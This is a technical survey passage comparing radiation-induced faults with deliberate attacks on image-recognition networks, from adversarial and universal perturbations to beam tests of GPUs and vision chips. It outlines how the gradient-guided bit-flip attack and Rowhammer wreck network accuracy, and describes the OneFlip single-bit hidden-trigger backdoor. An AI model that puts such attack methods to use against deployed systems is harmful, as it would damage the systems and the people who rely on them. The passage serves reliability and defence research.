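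In checks on three network designs, the formula predicted the required length to within about 10 per cent on average. The checks went no lower than a hundredth of the dimensions, where the gap is a factor of ten, so they did not directly test single random directions.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) later made that test in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. They added random noise to 200 ImageNet pictures and measured how strong it had to be for 1.5 per cent of the noise patterns to change the answer of the image network VGG-19. Their formula fitted the results well and gives a strength of about 0.51√d times what an attacker needs. The bell curve above gives 0.46√d, so the 19-layer network behaved much like a linear classifier in this respect. The team also found that most pictures kept their label when encoded with only 3 bits. All the networks in both studies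 date from 2014 or earlier, and newer ones may have more curved boundaries.

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) estimates that random noise must have a length of about 20,000 to fool a network on most ImageNet pictures. Dividing by 388 gives an adversarial length of about 52. The attacker changes a typical colour value by 0.13 brightness steps out of 255, whereas random noise has to change it by about 52 steps.

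### Hot pixels, dark levels and streaks

Sensor faults don't point in a random direction. Each one raises the brightness of a particular set of pixels S by some amount h, which shifts the linear score by

$$\Delta = h \sum_{i \in S} w_i .$$

If the weights share a sign, the shift grows in proportion to the number of pixels. It grows only with the square root of that number if positive and negative weights are mixed at random, because most of them cancel.

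Suppose a classifier labels the 1,000 × 1,000 grey picture from the first section with a margin of 8, and its million weights are all either +0.001 or −0.001, so that ‖w‖ = 1. An attacker then needs a change of length 8, while a typical random change needs a length of 8,000.

| Fault | Euclidean length | Signs of the weights it covers | Typical shift in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scattered hot pixels, each 200 steps too bright | 2,000 | mixed at random | 2 |
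| Streak of 50 pixels, each 200 steps too bright | about 1,414 | mixed at random | 1.4 |
| The same streak | about 1,414 | all the same | 10 |
| Every pixel 5 steps too bright | 5,000 | mixed at random | 5 |
| Every pixel 5 steps too bright | 5,000 | 50.5% positive | 50 |

The hot pixels reach the margin in the harmful direction only if their effect is four standard deviations from its average, which happens in about one in 30,000 patterns. The streak can change the decision if it falls on weights of the same sign. The raised dark level is the most dangerous because it needs only a tiny imbalance in the weights. If positive weights outnumber negative ones by 1,600 in a million, a rise of 5 steps uses up the margin.

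Weights in a real vision system are unlikely to be balanced. Clouds are usually brighter than the ground, so a cloud detector probably gives brightness a positive weight over large areas. A raised dark level would then make clear pictures look cloudier, and the satellite would delete them. As this model predicts, the networks that Lange and colleagues tested suffered more from dark current and streaks than from hot pixels, although the tests' severity scales were arbitrary.

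Franceschi and colleagues give a general formula for such cases. If noise has covariance matrix Σ, scaled so that its average squared length is 1, random noise must be longer than the worst case by a factor of about

$$\frac{\|w\|}{\|\sqrt{\Sigma}\,w\|} .$$

Independent noise in every pixel gives a factor of √d, which is 1,000 in the example. If all pixels rise and fall together, the factor becomes √d ‖w‖/|Σᵢ wᵢ|. This is 100 when 50.5 per cent of the weights are positive. When all the weights are positive, the factor is 1, so the random fault does as much harm as the best attack of the same length. If the weights sum to zero, the factor is infinite. The formula is an approximation here because it assumes noise that brightens pixels as often as it darkens them, and dark current only brightens them.

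The team also tested noise concentrated in the nearly white pixels of 30,000 pictures. Whether a picture had few such pixels or many, the noise strength needed to fool VGG-19 in 15 per cent of cases was mostly between 0.5√d and 2√d times the worst-case strength. Concentrating noise in a few pixels therefore doesn't by itself make it much more harmful. Pictures with large white areas needed stronger noise than predicted, perhaps because white pixels often belong to the background.

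The linear model also explains why one-pixel attacks are a poor stand-in for attacks in general. The strength of a one-pixel attack depends on the largest weight, whereas that of an ordinary attack depends on the length of the whole weight vector. No one-pixel attack works on the example classifier, because even a change of 255 steps shifts its score by only 0.255, but an attacker who may change every pixel succeeds by changing each by a hundredth of a step. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) makes the same point about neural networks, which may be vulnerable to ordinary attacks but resist one-pixel attacks, or the reverse.

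The best pixel is also not much better than a typical one. If the weights follow a bell curve, the largest of d weights is about √(2 ln d) times the typical size, according to a result in Franceschi and colleagues' paper. For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 inputs, that factor is 4, far less than √d, which is 55, so it is not surprising that trying random pixels often worked for Su and colleagues.

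The effects of faults and attacks can also add up. If hot pixels have already shifted the score by 2 in the harmful direction, an attacker needs a change of length 6 instead of 8. This may partly explain why one-pixel attacks worked more often on the noisy Kaggle pictures, where the networks were less confident.

### Size limits and patterns that repeat

A size limit cannot separate the harmful faults in the table above from the harmless ones, because the streak has the same length whether it shifts the score by 1.4 or by 10. A limit large enough to include the faults is also useless as a test, because it permits far stronger attacks. For example, a limit that includes a hot pixel would have to let each value change by up to 200 steps, which would let an attacker redraw most of the picture.

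Size limits also apply to one picture at a time, whereas fixed-pattern noise adds nearly the same pattern to every frame. The closest adversarial equivalent is a **universal perturbation**, a single pattern that fools a network on most pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build one by going through a set of pictures repeatedly until the pattern fools the network often enough. Whenever the current pattern fails on a picture, they add the smallest change that would push that picture across a class boundary, then shrink the pattern if it exceeds the size limit.

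Such patterns, with changes of at most 10 steps, fooled six ImageNet networks on 78 to 94 per cent of pictures not used to build them. The patterns also worked on networks they were not built for. One built for VGG-19 changed the answers of each of the other five networks on at least half of the pictures.

The team then compared patterns of equal length on a network called CaffeNet. At a length of 2,000, or about 5 steps per colour value, they found these rates:

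| Pattern, same length in each case | Pictures whose label changed |
|---|---|
| Searched universal perturbation | 85% |
| Random mix of 100 especially sensitive directions | 38% |
| Fully random direction | 10% |

The result in the middle row explains why universal perturbations exist. The team calculated the direction of the nearest class boundary for each picture and found that these directions mostly lie in a small set shared by many pictures. A pattern from that set makes the network misclassify many pictures, even without further search.

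The bottom row gives a reasonable first estimate for fixed-pattern noise. Uncorrected noise of 5 steps per value might change about a tenth of the labels, mostly on pictures that were already close to a boundary. This estimate comes from one old network and assumes a pattern without structure. Damage that forms bands or a brightness gradient could change more or fewer labels, depending on how much the pattern overlaps with the sensitive directions. The team also tried a smooth pattern, the average of the ImageNet pictures, and it did much less harm than the universal perturbation of the same length.

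A random fault pattern is harder to correct when it repeats in every picture. If a passing particle spoils one picture, the camera can take another, which will probably be good. Fixed-pattern noise varies randomly between cameras but stays the same in every picture a camera takes. If it pushes a scene across the network's decision boundary, it will do so again in the next picture, so a majority vote over several frames won't help.

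### Chosen and random bit flips

The same comparison applies to a network's weights, where the number format matters most. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) attacked networks whose weights are 8-bit integers. The bits in each weight represent −128, 64, 32 and so on down to 1, multiplied by a scale shared across the layer, so no single flip can make a weight enormous.

The bit-flip search uses the gradient to estimate how much flipping each bit would change the network's error. In each layer, it flips the bit with the steepest gradient, records the new error and restores the bit. It then flips the bit that raised the error most across all layers, keeps that flip and repeats the process. The attacker needs the weights and a small batch of images, but not the correct labels.

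Flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, a common image network, from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent on ImageNet, which is no better than guessing. Flipping 100 random bits reduced accuracy by 0.6 per cent. Over 20 runs on CIFAR-10, four smaller networks with 8-bit weights fell to roughly chance accuracy after 6 to 31 chosen flips. The probability that 13 random flips would hit the same 13 bits in ResNet-18 is about 1 in 10⁹⁴. Other combinations would also be damaging, but the small effect of 100 random flips suggests that they are rare.

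This gap nearly disappears with 32-bit floating-point weights. Rakin and colleagues report that flipping the highest exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight could make ResNet-18 fail completely. Each weight has one such bit among its 32, so 100 random flips have a 96 per cent chance of hitting at least one. Not every such flip is fatal, because later steps can remove some of the enormous values these flips produce. The result still fits the cloud-detection test, in which random exponent flips did the most damage, although only about one in eight of them would have hit the highest exponent bit.

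The previous section estimated about nine flips a day in a U-Net with 31 million floating-point weights in unprotected memory. At that rate, the highest exponent bit of some weight would flip about every three and a half days. With its weights stored as 8-bit integers, the network would use a quarter of the memory and collect about 65 flips in a month, fewer than the 100 that barely affected ResNet-18. Converting the weights to integers therefore protects well against random flips, but does little against a deliberate attack such as the 13-flip one.

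An attacker can flip bits from software with Rowhammer, a technique that reads some rows of memory so often that cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge. Error-correcting memory handles random upsets well because two particles rarely hit the same word before the first error is repaired. But a Rowhammer attacker can concentrate more flips in one word than the code can handle, and Rakin and colleagues consider error-correcting memory a broken defence against the technique.

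Other attacks are designed to leave the network's normal accuracy intact. SecurityWeek's *OneFlip*, a 2025 news report, describes an attack by Qiang Zeng's team at George Mason University that flips a single chosen bit. The altered network works normally until someone shows it a specially designed trigger pattern, which produces the wrong answer the attacker wants. A particle could in principle flip the same bit, but nobody would supply the matching trigger, so in practice radiation cannot cause this kind of failure.

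The attacker must know the weights and run a program on the same physical machine as the model, whereas radiation can cause faults when neither condition holds. According to SecurityWeek, the team rates the practical risk of the attack as low in its paper, but Zeng told the outlet that the risk is high for an attacker with moderate resources, because many companies publish their weights and cloud customers share machines. The disagreement is mostly about how often both conditions hold.

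Real attackers have less control than these studies assume. *ROBBIN* (2026), also on hidden triggers, notes that only about 0.05 per cent of memory cells are vulnerable to Rowhammer and that their positions differ from device to device. The flips an attacker wants therefore never exactly match those the memory allows, and unwanted flips occur alongside them. As *ROBBIN* warns, one stray flip in an exponent bit can change a floating-point weight by orders of magnitude and wreck the model. The paper says the same of sign bits, but flipping a sign bit does not change a weight's magnitude. Thirteen flips is thus a theoretical worst case, and an attack on real memory will include some of the same accidental damage that radiation causes.

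### Training against attacks or on simulated faults

Adversarial training replaces training images with the most damaging altered versions that a search can find within a limit on the size of the change. The alternative, often called fault augmentation, adds random simulated damage, such as hot pixels, streaks and raised dark levels. The linear classifier illustrates the benefits of each method.

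If an attacker may change every value by up to ε steps, the score can move by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore tries to achieve

$$m > \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| .$$

A classifier that meets this condition also tolerates any rise in dark level up to ε, whatever the signs of its weights. Hot pixels exceed the usual limit of 8 steps, but the condition still gives some protection against them. A 200-step defect can't change the decision unless the affected pixels hold at least 4 per cent (8/200) of the total absolute weight, which would take 40,000 hot pixels in the example above.

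The example classifier would need a margin of 8,000 to withstand every change of up to 8 steps, but its margin is 8. To narrow that gap, training has to give up weights that help on ordinary pictures but that an attacker could exploit. In a neural network, robustness to these small changes is also less certain to carry over to hot pixels, because a 200-step change may take the picture far from the region that training covered.

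Fault augmentation penalises only the directions in which faults actually move the score. Suppose training minimises the squared difference between the score and a target y, and the simulated faults have mean μ and covariance Σ. The average error is then

$$\left(y - b - w\cdot x - w\cdot\mu\right)^2 + w^{\top}\Sigma\,w .$$

The last term is the variance that the faults add to the score. If the dark level varies during training, this term is smallest when the weights sum to zero, which makes the classifier insensitive to overall brightness. With streaks, the term is smaller when the weights along a line cancel. It doesn't penalize weights in directions that the simulated faults leave unchanged, so an attacker can still use those directions.

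This training can also reduce accuracy on clean pictures, but only where the faults resemble useful information. For example, overall brightness helps a detector recognise clouds, so a detector trained to ignore brightness loses useful information. Engineers can limit this drop in accuracy by simulating only the dark-level changes that remain after they subtract a recent dark frame.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether training on known perturbations protects a network against new ones. They trained a network for five more rounds, adding one of ten universal perturbations to about half of the pictures. A new perturbation found after this training fooled the network on 76.2 per cent of pictures, down from 93.7 per cent before. When they repeated the procedure with fresh perturbations, the rate was 80.0 per cent. The extra training also slightly increased the error rate on clean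 pictures.

This is discouraging for defence against attackers, who can search for a new attack after every round of training. Radiation doesn't adapt, so a camera's next hot pixels will follow roughly the same distribution as its previous ones. Training on simulated faults can therefore work well if the simulation is accurate. The main risk is an inaccurate simulation, such as one that uses only Gaussian noise and so leaves out the long tail in Hubble's data.

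Lange and colleagues' doubts about adversarial training in space are well founded for scattered hot pixels, which do far less harm than a change of the same length found by an attacker's search. They also hold for flipped weights, because training on attacked images doesn't prepare a network for damage to its parameters. Their doubts are less justified for raised dark levels and streaks, where a fault can approach the worst case and adversarial training should help. Even there, dark-frame subtraction and training on simulated faults address the same weakness more directly and probably with fewer drawbacks.

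A direct test would train three versions of the same cloud detector, one normally, one on attacked pictures and one on simulated faults, and compare them on clean and damaged pictures. This would show which training works best against radiation only, and a satellite operator who also expects attackers needs protection against both.

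## Object detectors on graphics processors in a neutron beam

In the experiments covered in the last two sections, researchers chose which bits to flip, mostly in weights held in memory. In a neutron beam, particles strike the chip at random, including the circuits that do arithmetic and control execution. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues ran object detectors on graphics processors (GPUs) in such beams, then tried to reproduce the errors in software. A single particle often corrupted many numbers at once, and flipping one bit at a time in software can't reproduce that.

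### The chips, the networks and the beam

The team tested two Nvidia GPUs, the Tesla K40 (Kepler generation, 2013) and the Tesla V100 (Volta generation, 2017). The K40 ran YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN, which draw boxes around the objects in a picture and name them, and ResNet, which only classifies pictures. The V100 ran a later detector, YOLOv3, in both 16-bit and 32-bit precision. The beams were at ChipIR, a test station at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in Britain, and at Los Alamos in the United States. Each network ran in the beam for at least 24 hours, not counting restarts. A watchdog program relaunched the detector when it hung, and a remote-controlled switch cut the power when the whole computer stopped responding.

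The team wanted to irradiate the processor but not the separate memory chips around it. For the K40, they narrowed the beam to two centimetres. The V100's memory is too close to its processor for that, so they tested the V100 only with error-correcting code (ECC) switched on. The comparison between ECC on and ECC off therefore uses only the K40 results.

The team kept errors below one per 1,000 runs so that two neutrons would rarely disturb the same run. If errors arrive independently at 0.001 per run, the chance of two in one run is about 0.001²/2, or one in two million. Many faults don't change the output, so two faults occur in the same run more often than this. With ten faults for every visible error, about one faulty output in 100 would involve a second fault. That is still rare enough to conclude that a single particle is usually the cause when a whole block of numbers is wrong.

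The beam delivered 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, against 13 per hour at sea level. The acceleration is therefore

$$\frac{3.5\times10^{6}\times 3600}{13}\approx 9.7\times10^{8},$$

or nearly a billion. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues put it at about eight orders of magnitude in one place and at "8×" in another, where they probably lost the power of ten. Matana Luza, Ruospo and colleagues (2021), in *Emulating the Effects of Radiation-Induced Soft-Errors for the Reliability Assessment*, also give about a billion for ChipIR. The claim that the tests represent more than 380,000 years of natural operation is too modest as well, because 24 hours in this beam already correspond to 2.7 million years.

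These slips don't affect the results, since the team published only relative error rates to protect commercial information. The limit of one error per 1,000 runs still allows a rough estimate of the absolute rate. If a detector takes 50 milliseconds per picture, it made at most one error every 50 seconds in the beam, equivalent to one about every 1,500 years at sea level.

That is hard to reconcile with Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues (2022), who write in *Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* that a modern GPU has roughly one error every three to four years at the same natural flux. At ChipIR, such a GPU would have about nine errors a second and spoil nearly half the pictures. They may have counted errors in main memory, which the narrow beam missed, but the two rates differ by a factor of more than 400. A measured cross-section is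 a better source for an absolute rate.

### Critical errors with and without ECC

Crashes were more common than silent data corruptions (SDCs) in every network test. Among the SDCs, the share that changed the classification or the detected objects rose steeply when the team switched ECC on. The ResNet figures come from team member Rech's 2022 slides, *Can we Rely on Self-Driving Cars*.

| Network on the K40 | Critical share of SDCs, ECC off | Critical share of SDCs, ECC on |
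|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | 8% | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5% | 25% |
| ResNet | 8% | 16% |

With ECC on, the critical share for YOLOv3 on the V100 was 21 per cent with 16-bit numbers and 27 per cent with 32-bit numbers.

The share of critical errors can rise because there are more critical errors or fewer tolerable ones, so one also needs the totals. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues write that ECC lowered the total SDC rate by 21 per cent for YOLOv1, 13.6 per cent for Faster R-CNN and 22 per cent for ResNet. If the total without ECC is set at 100 for each network, ECC raises the number of critical errors from 8 to 0.61 × 79 = 48 for YOLOv1 and from 5 to 0.25 × 86.4 = 22 for Faster R-CNN.

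Taken literally, the figures mean that ECC multiplied critical errors by six in one network and by four in the other. The team reports no such increase in its summary. There, the team says that ECC fails to reduce critical errors and that it can cut the overall error rate by an order of magnitude, which is a much larger fall than 21 per cent. The team also doesn't explain how ECC would create so many harmful errors.

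A short conference paper on the same measurements offers a way out. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Deep Neural Networks Neutrons-Induced Error Model*, write that the rate with ECC *is* 21, 13.6 and 22 per cent of the rate without it. The two wordings lead to very different numbers of critical errors:

| Network | Critical errors, ECC off | ECC on, if the total falls *by* 21, 13.6 and 22% | ECC on, if the total falls *to* 21, 13.6 and 22% |
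|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | 8 | 48 | 13 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5 | 22 | 3 |
| ResNet | 8 | 12 | 4 |

The last column is much more plausible. Total SDCs fall by a factor of 4.5 to 7, while critical errors change by no more than a factor of about two. It also agrees with an earlier journal paper from the same group, Santos, Pimenta and colleagues. *Analyzing and Increasing the Reliability of Convolutional Neural Networks on GPUs* reports that ECC "dramatically reduces" SDCs but not the number of critical ones. The word "less" in the later paper is probably a slip.

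Calling ECC "ineffective" is a little harsh, since critical errors in Faster R-CNN and ResNet fell by a third to a half. The rise in critical errors from 8 to 13 in YOLOv1 may be chance. If the team saw 100 SDCs without ECC, a count of 8 critical ones would be uncertain by about 3 either way. ECC seems mostly to repair errors that would have done no harm. In Faster R-CNN it removed about 86 of every 100 SDCs, and fewer than 2 of those 86 were critical.

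The often-quoted 61 per cent is therefore a poor measure of danger. Faster R-CNN has a much smaller critical share, but its total SDC rate is more than ten times YOLO's. If that ratio holds with ECC on, Faster R-CNN produces at least four times as many critical errors per hour as YOLO.

ECC can also cause crashes, because it stops the program when it finds two flipped bits in a word, an error it can't repair. Crash rates rose by up to 30 per cent with ECC on. The effect depends on the kind of crash. Fernandes dos Santos, Malde and colleagues (2022) found in *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs* that ECC made GPU programs fail at launch more often but cut crashes from illegal memory addresses by up to 92 per cent.

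### How one particle corrupts a block of numbers

Between 70 and 86 per cent of the operations in the tested networks belong to matrix multiplication. Each element of the product C = AB is a sum,

$$c_{ij}=\sum_k a_{ik}\,b_{kj},$$

and the shape of an error in C depends on where the particle strikes.

If a fault corrupts one running sum in the matrix product C = AB, a **single** element of C is wrong. If it changes a cached input a_ik by Δ, every c_ij in row i that the GPU computes from the bad copy shifts by Δ b_kj, producing a wrong **line**. In a convolutional layer, a row can hold one filter's response at every position in the image, so one bad weight can disturb that filter's output across the whole image.

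A **block** error comes from the way a GPU divides its work. The GPU cuts C into rectangular tiles and gives each one to a group of cores with its own fast memory. Control circuits determine which part of the tile each thread (a parallel strand of the program) computes and when threads wait for one another. A particle that disturbs those circuits can corrupt much of the tile. The team calls this shape "square", although it includes any rectangle of four or more elements. Errors with no clear pattern go in a fourth class, **random**.

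According to Rech's slides, 43 per cent of the errors in convolutions on GPUs affected single elements, 12 per cent lines and 45 per cent blocks. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues consider blocks potentially the most harmful, which makes sense because a wrong value inside a block has few correct neighbours to outweigh it.

ECC can't prevent most block errors because it protects only stored data. On these GPUs, it covers the registers, shared memory and caches. When an adder produces a wrong sum, the memory calculates valid check bits for the wrong number, so later checks detect no error. A scheduler that sends a thread to the wrong place doesn't alter any protected word. Turning ECC on makes single and line errors rarer, so block errors make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

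*Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model*, by Nvidia researchers and Rech, describes other gaps. A bit flip in an unprotected instruction buffer can corrupt the result in all 32 threads of what Nvidia calls a warp, a group that executes the same instruction together. A flip in a buffer between two caches can corrupt a stretch of data that many threads then read.

Memory can also fail in ways that ordinary ECC can't correct. Matana Luza and colleagues put a 64-megabit memory chip in the ChipIR beam for about 45 hours, wrote test patterns to it and read them back. Besides flipped and stuck bits, they saw block errors across as many as 2,048 addresses, probably from a brief malfunction in the circuits that read a column of cells. Ordinary ECC can't correct these errors because they flip several bits in the same word. At sea level, the chip would have about 38 isolated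 errors and 0.6 block errors per billion hours. But if each block error reached 2,048 addresses, block errors would corrupt about 30 times as many words as isolated errors.

Better error-correcting codes can help with memory faults. ISIS, the neutron source that supplies ChipIR, reports that Nvidia tested GPU memory there, identified the structures that neutrons affect most and designed a code that corrects more errors with less risk of silent corruption. Such a code has no effect on faults in arithmetic units and schedulers.

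### Four ways to inject a fault

A beam test records the wrong output but not the fault that caused it. To trace the causes, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected faults with NVBitFI, the tool that Lange and colleagues couldn't apply to their cloud detectors. The tool works by changing the result of an instruction. The team extended it to cover whole warps and used four fault models:

1. **Single bit flip:** one bit changes in the result of one instruction in one thread.
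2. **Single random value:** a random number replaces that entire result.
3. **Warp random value:** random numbers replace the results in all 32 threads of a warp.
4. **Warp zero value:** zeros replace the results in all 32 threads.

The two warp models come from simulations of a GPU's circuits, in which one fault in a shared unit affected every thread in a warp. Such simulations are more exact but slow. The team estimates that simulating one configuration of the matrix test would take 480,000 hours, or about 55 years.

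In plain matrix multiplication, a single bit flip always corrupted only one element. Without tensor cores, the GPU's special matrix units, warp-wide faults produced blocks of corrupted elements 99 per cent of the time with 16-bit numbers and 95 per cent with 32-bit numbers. With tensor cores, the figures fell to 95 and 69 per cent, which the team attributes partly to differences in rounding.

For YOLOv3, the team injected 2,000 faults per model at each precision. The approximate values below follow from the ratios they report.

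| Source of the errors | Critical SDCs, 16-bit | Critical SDCs, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Single bit flip | about 7% | about 3% |
| Single random value | 26.9% | 39.0% |
| Warp random value | 45.7% | 50.1% |
| All four models mixed | about 24% | about 27% |
| Neutron beam | 21% | 27% |

The mixture gave 3.53 times as many critical errors as single bit flips with 16-bit numbers and 8.66 times as many with 32-bit ones. Most single flips land in a number's less significant bits, where they barely affect the network's output, and a 32-bit number has more of these bits. Setting values to zero did little harm, even across a whole warp. The team compares these faults to dropout, a training method that sets parts of a network to zero.

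The close match with the beam is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team injected equal numbers of all four faults, and real faults need not occur in equal numbers. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* concludes that faults in a GPU's pipelines mostly appear as flipped bits in one register of one thread. If nine faults in ten were single bit flips and the tenth put random values in a whole warp, the critical share with 32-bit numbers would be about 8 per cent, far below the 27 per cent measured in the beam. Either the larger faults are common in a working detector, or the match is partly luck.

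To save time, the team injected faults only on pictures in which the beam had already caused critical errors. Those pictures are probably more fragile than average, which would raise the critical share in the injections but not in the beam. The team also reports that 25.7 per cent of all injected faults affected the 32-bit output. This is less than the 27 per cent their ratios imply for critical errors alone, so the two figures may not be shares of the same total.

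Even so, a single bit flip can't represent every fault in a GPU. All four models ran on the same pictures, so the choice of pictures can't easily explain a 3.5- to 8.7-fold gap. In the matrix test, single flips never produced the lines and blocks of errors that the beam often produced. Single flips remain a reasonable model for faults in weights stored in unprotected memory, the case that Lange and colleagues tested. Tests of faults that arise during computation need larger errors in several places at once, in proportions that still have to be measured.

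### Catching the errors that ECC misses

A check on the result of a calculation can catch faults that a check on memory can't. For a matrix product, software can add up each column of A, multiply that row of sums by B and compare the outcome with the column sums of C, because

$$\sum_k\Big(\sum_i a_{ik}\Big)b_{kj}=\sum_i c_{ij}.$$

A mismatch identifies a bad column, and the same check on the rows identifies a bad row. If only one element is wrong, it lies where the bad row and column cross, and the size of the mismatch gives the correction. Blocks of wrong elements are harder to repair because many rows and columns have mismatches at once. Santos and colleagues report that this method can correct more than 87 per cent of the critical silent data corruptions (SDCs) in a network.

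They also changed the max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small group and so always pass on an abnormally large one. In Rech's description, the altered layer raises an alarm when a value exceeds ten times the largest one seen without faults, and the system discards the picture. This detected up to 98 per cent of critical SDCs. Discarding one picture is acceptable for a car's camera, which takes another a moment later, but less so for a satellite that won't pass the same place again for days.

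Cavagnero and colleagues instead made the network more tolerant of faults. They capped the values passed between layers at six, moved this cap to directly after each convolution, and trained the network while injecting blocks, lines and scattered errors. On small images, the critical share fell from 37.4 to 3.7 per cent, while accuracy without faults fell from 92.2 to 91.3 per cent. This supports the previous section's argument for training on simulated faults, although the test also used injected faults rather than a beam. The choice of fault model also mattered, since in the team's experience single bit flips made no difference to the training.

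### Newer processors and vision transformers

The K40 and V100 are several generations old, and so are the detectors. GPUs still share control circuits among many threads, so one particle should be able to corrupt a block. The percentages are less likely to carry over, because they depend on transistor size, the parts that ECC covers and the network.

Later tests have moved on to vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers (the patch embedding), and use units called attention heads to compare every patch with every other. In *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) report testing six of them at ChipIR on a small, low-power Google chip that calculates with 8-bit integers. They write that 266 hours in the beam correspond to 258 billion years of natural exposure, and ISIS's *Testing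 the robustness of new AI technology for image processing* repeats the figure. It should be 258 billion hours, or about 29 million years, because the team's own conversion equates one minute of beam with 1,844 years.

Few of the errors changed the classification, and when one did, the correct class was still among the network's top five. The number format may partly explain this. In earlier convolution tests on Google's chips, Rech found that 91 per cent of wrong values were off by one step, whereas errors on GPUs ranged from tiny to enormous. Block errors were also rarer on Google's chips, at 11 per cent of errors compared with 45 per cent on GPUs.

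Crashes were much rarer than SDCs, the reverse of the GPU results. But the software that controls the chip ran on a separate computer outside the beam. In an aircraft, radiation would reach both, so the test is weak evidence of how often the complete system would stop.

ViT-16, which has 16 attention heads, had 5.3 times the silent data corruption (SDC) rate of ViT-8, which has eight. The team traced the increase to the number of heads, since making each head larger hardly changed the rate. The higher rate isn't a good reason to prefer ViT-8 for ordinary use, because ViT-8 gets 7 per cent of pictures wrong without any radiation, compared with 3 per cent for ViT-16, and natural neutron errors are far too rare to close that gap.

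Coelho and colleagues looked for the most vulnerable part of the networks by running individual parts in the beam, recording the corrupted results, and then feeding them into the complete network. This meant they did not have to assume a fault model. Transformer layers had the most errors, but those errors rarely changed the answer. Errors in the patch embedding changed it in about 15 per cent of cases for ViT-8 and 20 per cent for ViT-16. Every later layer depends on this first step, and it lacks the shortcut that adds other layers' results to a clean copy of their input. It is also a tiny part of the computation, so running it twice and comparing the results would add little computation.

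*Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* evaluates 12 vision transformers on two Nvidia GPU designs, using more than 70 hours of beam tests and more than 600 hours of fault simulation. It also introduces MaxiMals, a method that finds and corrects corrupted values using limits tuned on the experiments. MaxiMals corrected 90.7 per cent of critical failures and added as little as 5.61 per cent to the running time.

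## Commercial vision chips tested for use in orbit

Small satellites seldom have enough power for a large graphics processor. Many carry low-power chips designed for drones, cameras and other products used on Earth. Neutron tests are weak evidence of how these chips will behave in orbit, so engineers also test them with protons.

### The Myriad X in a proton beam

Intel's Movidius Myriad X is a vision processing unit, a chip designed to run neural networks on images. In *Proton single-event effects tolerance testing of a vision processing unit*, Badat (2025) exposed the chip to 66 MeV protons while it ran two networks, the compact object detector YOLOv7-tiny and a custom one-layer network called PlusOne.

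Badat could send the chip a network and its inputs and read the results, but couldn't look inside the chip. YOLO has so many layers that a wrong bounding box is hard to trace to the original fault, but errors in PlusOne were easier to trace. If PlusOne adds one to every input, as its name suggests, an input of 7 should give 8, and an output of 72 would indicate a flipped bit worth 64. Some errors recurred, which suggested possible weak points in the firmware, the control software built into the chip.

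The measured cross-sections ranged from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁹ cm². At the upper end, a fluence of a billion protons per square centimetre causes one error on average. To get a rate, suppose that a million protons cross each square centimetre of the chip per day. This is a round number for illustration, since the real flux depends on altitude, shielding and the Sun. Then

$$\lambda = 10^{-9}\ \text{cm}^2 \times 10^{6}\ \text{cm}^{-2}\,\text{day}^{-1} = 10^{-3}\ \text{per day},$$

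or one error about every 2.7 years. At 10⁻¹¹ cm² it would be one every 270 years. A thousand satellites with the higher cross-section would together have about one error a day.

These numbers are small for a single satellite, because a network that classifies 1,000 pictures a day with 95 per cent accuracy makes 50 mistakes a day even without radiation. The comparison changes if a flipped bit persists in a stored weight, since it can then affect every later picture until the weight is corrected.

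If nine-tenths of the protons arrive during one hour a day over the South Atlantic Anomaly, switching the chip off for that hour would prevent nine-tenths of the errors and reduce its working time by 4 per cent, although the chip would still accumulate radiation dose while off.

The Myriad X stopped working at about 65.77 krad(Si), measured as the dose absorbed in silicon. A chip that absorbs 1 krad a year would reach that dose in about 66 years, and one that absorbs 10 krad a year would reach it in about six and a half. Engineers would plan for a lower dose because individual chips vary. The camera may also degrade before the chip fails. The X-ray sensors in the first section had more than 100 times their original dark current after only 8.4 krad from protons.

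The dose also helps show how precise the cross-sections are. Those sensors received 8.4 krad from 5.3 × 10¹⁰ protons per square centimetre at 50 MeV. Protons at 66 MeV each deposit slightly less energy, so 66 krad corresponds to roughly 4 to 5 × 10¹¹ protons per square centimetre. If one chip took that whole fluence, a cross-section of 10⁻⁹ cm² would mean 400 to 500 errors, enough for a good estimate. A cross-section of 10⁻¹¹ cm² would mean only four or five errors, with an uncertainty of about 50 per cent.

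Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about the chip in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*. They cite a 2022 proton test as evidence that the Myriad X and Google's Edge TPU suit only short missions in low orbit, but don't give the supporting figures. Judged by Badat's dose limit alone, the chip could last several years in many low orbits. The case for limiting it to short missions would be stronger if a heavy ion could destroy it, which a proton test can't rule out.

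Badat found that post-processing the detector's output removed many wrong predictions. Software can, for example, discard a box that extends beyond the picture or an object that appears in only one frame. It can't restore an object that the detector missed, and it may let through a false box of ordinary size and confidence. For a satellite that looks for ships or fires, missed objects probably matter more than false boxes.

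### What the flight of Φ-Sat-1 can show

The Myriad X succeeded the Myriad 2, which ran the cloud detector on Φ-Sat-1. That mission is good evidence that a commercial vision chip can work in orbit, but much weaker evidence about silent errors, because the team had no radiation-free run for comparison. Lange and colleagues found the same gap in flight tests generally.

Operators could fill this gap by sending some raw pictures to the ground, processing them on an identical chip and comparing the outputs bit by bit. They would have to include pictures that the satellite had marked for deletion, because otherwise the comparison would miss the most serious errors, in which a fault causes the chip to label a clear picture as cloudy.

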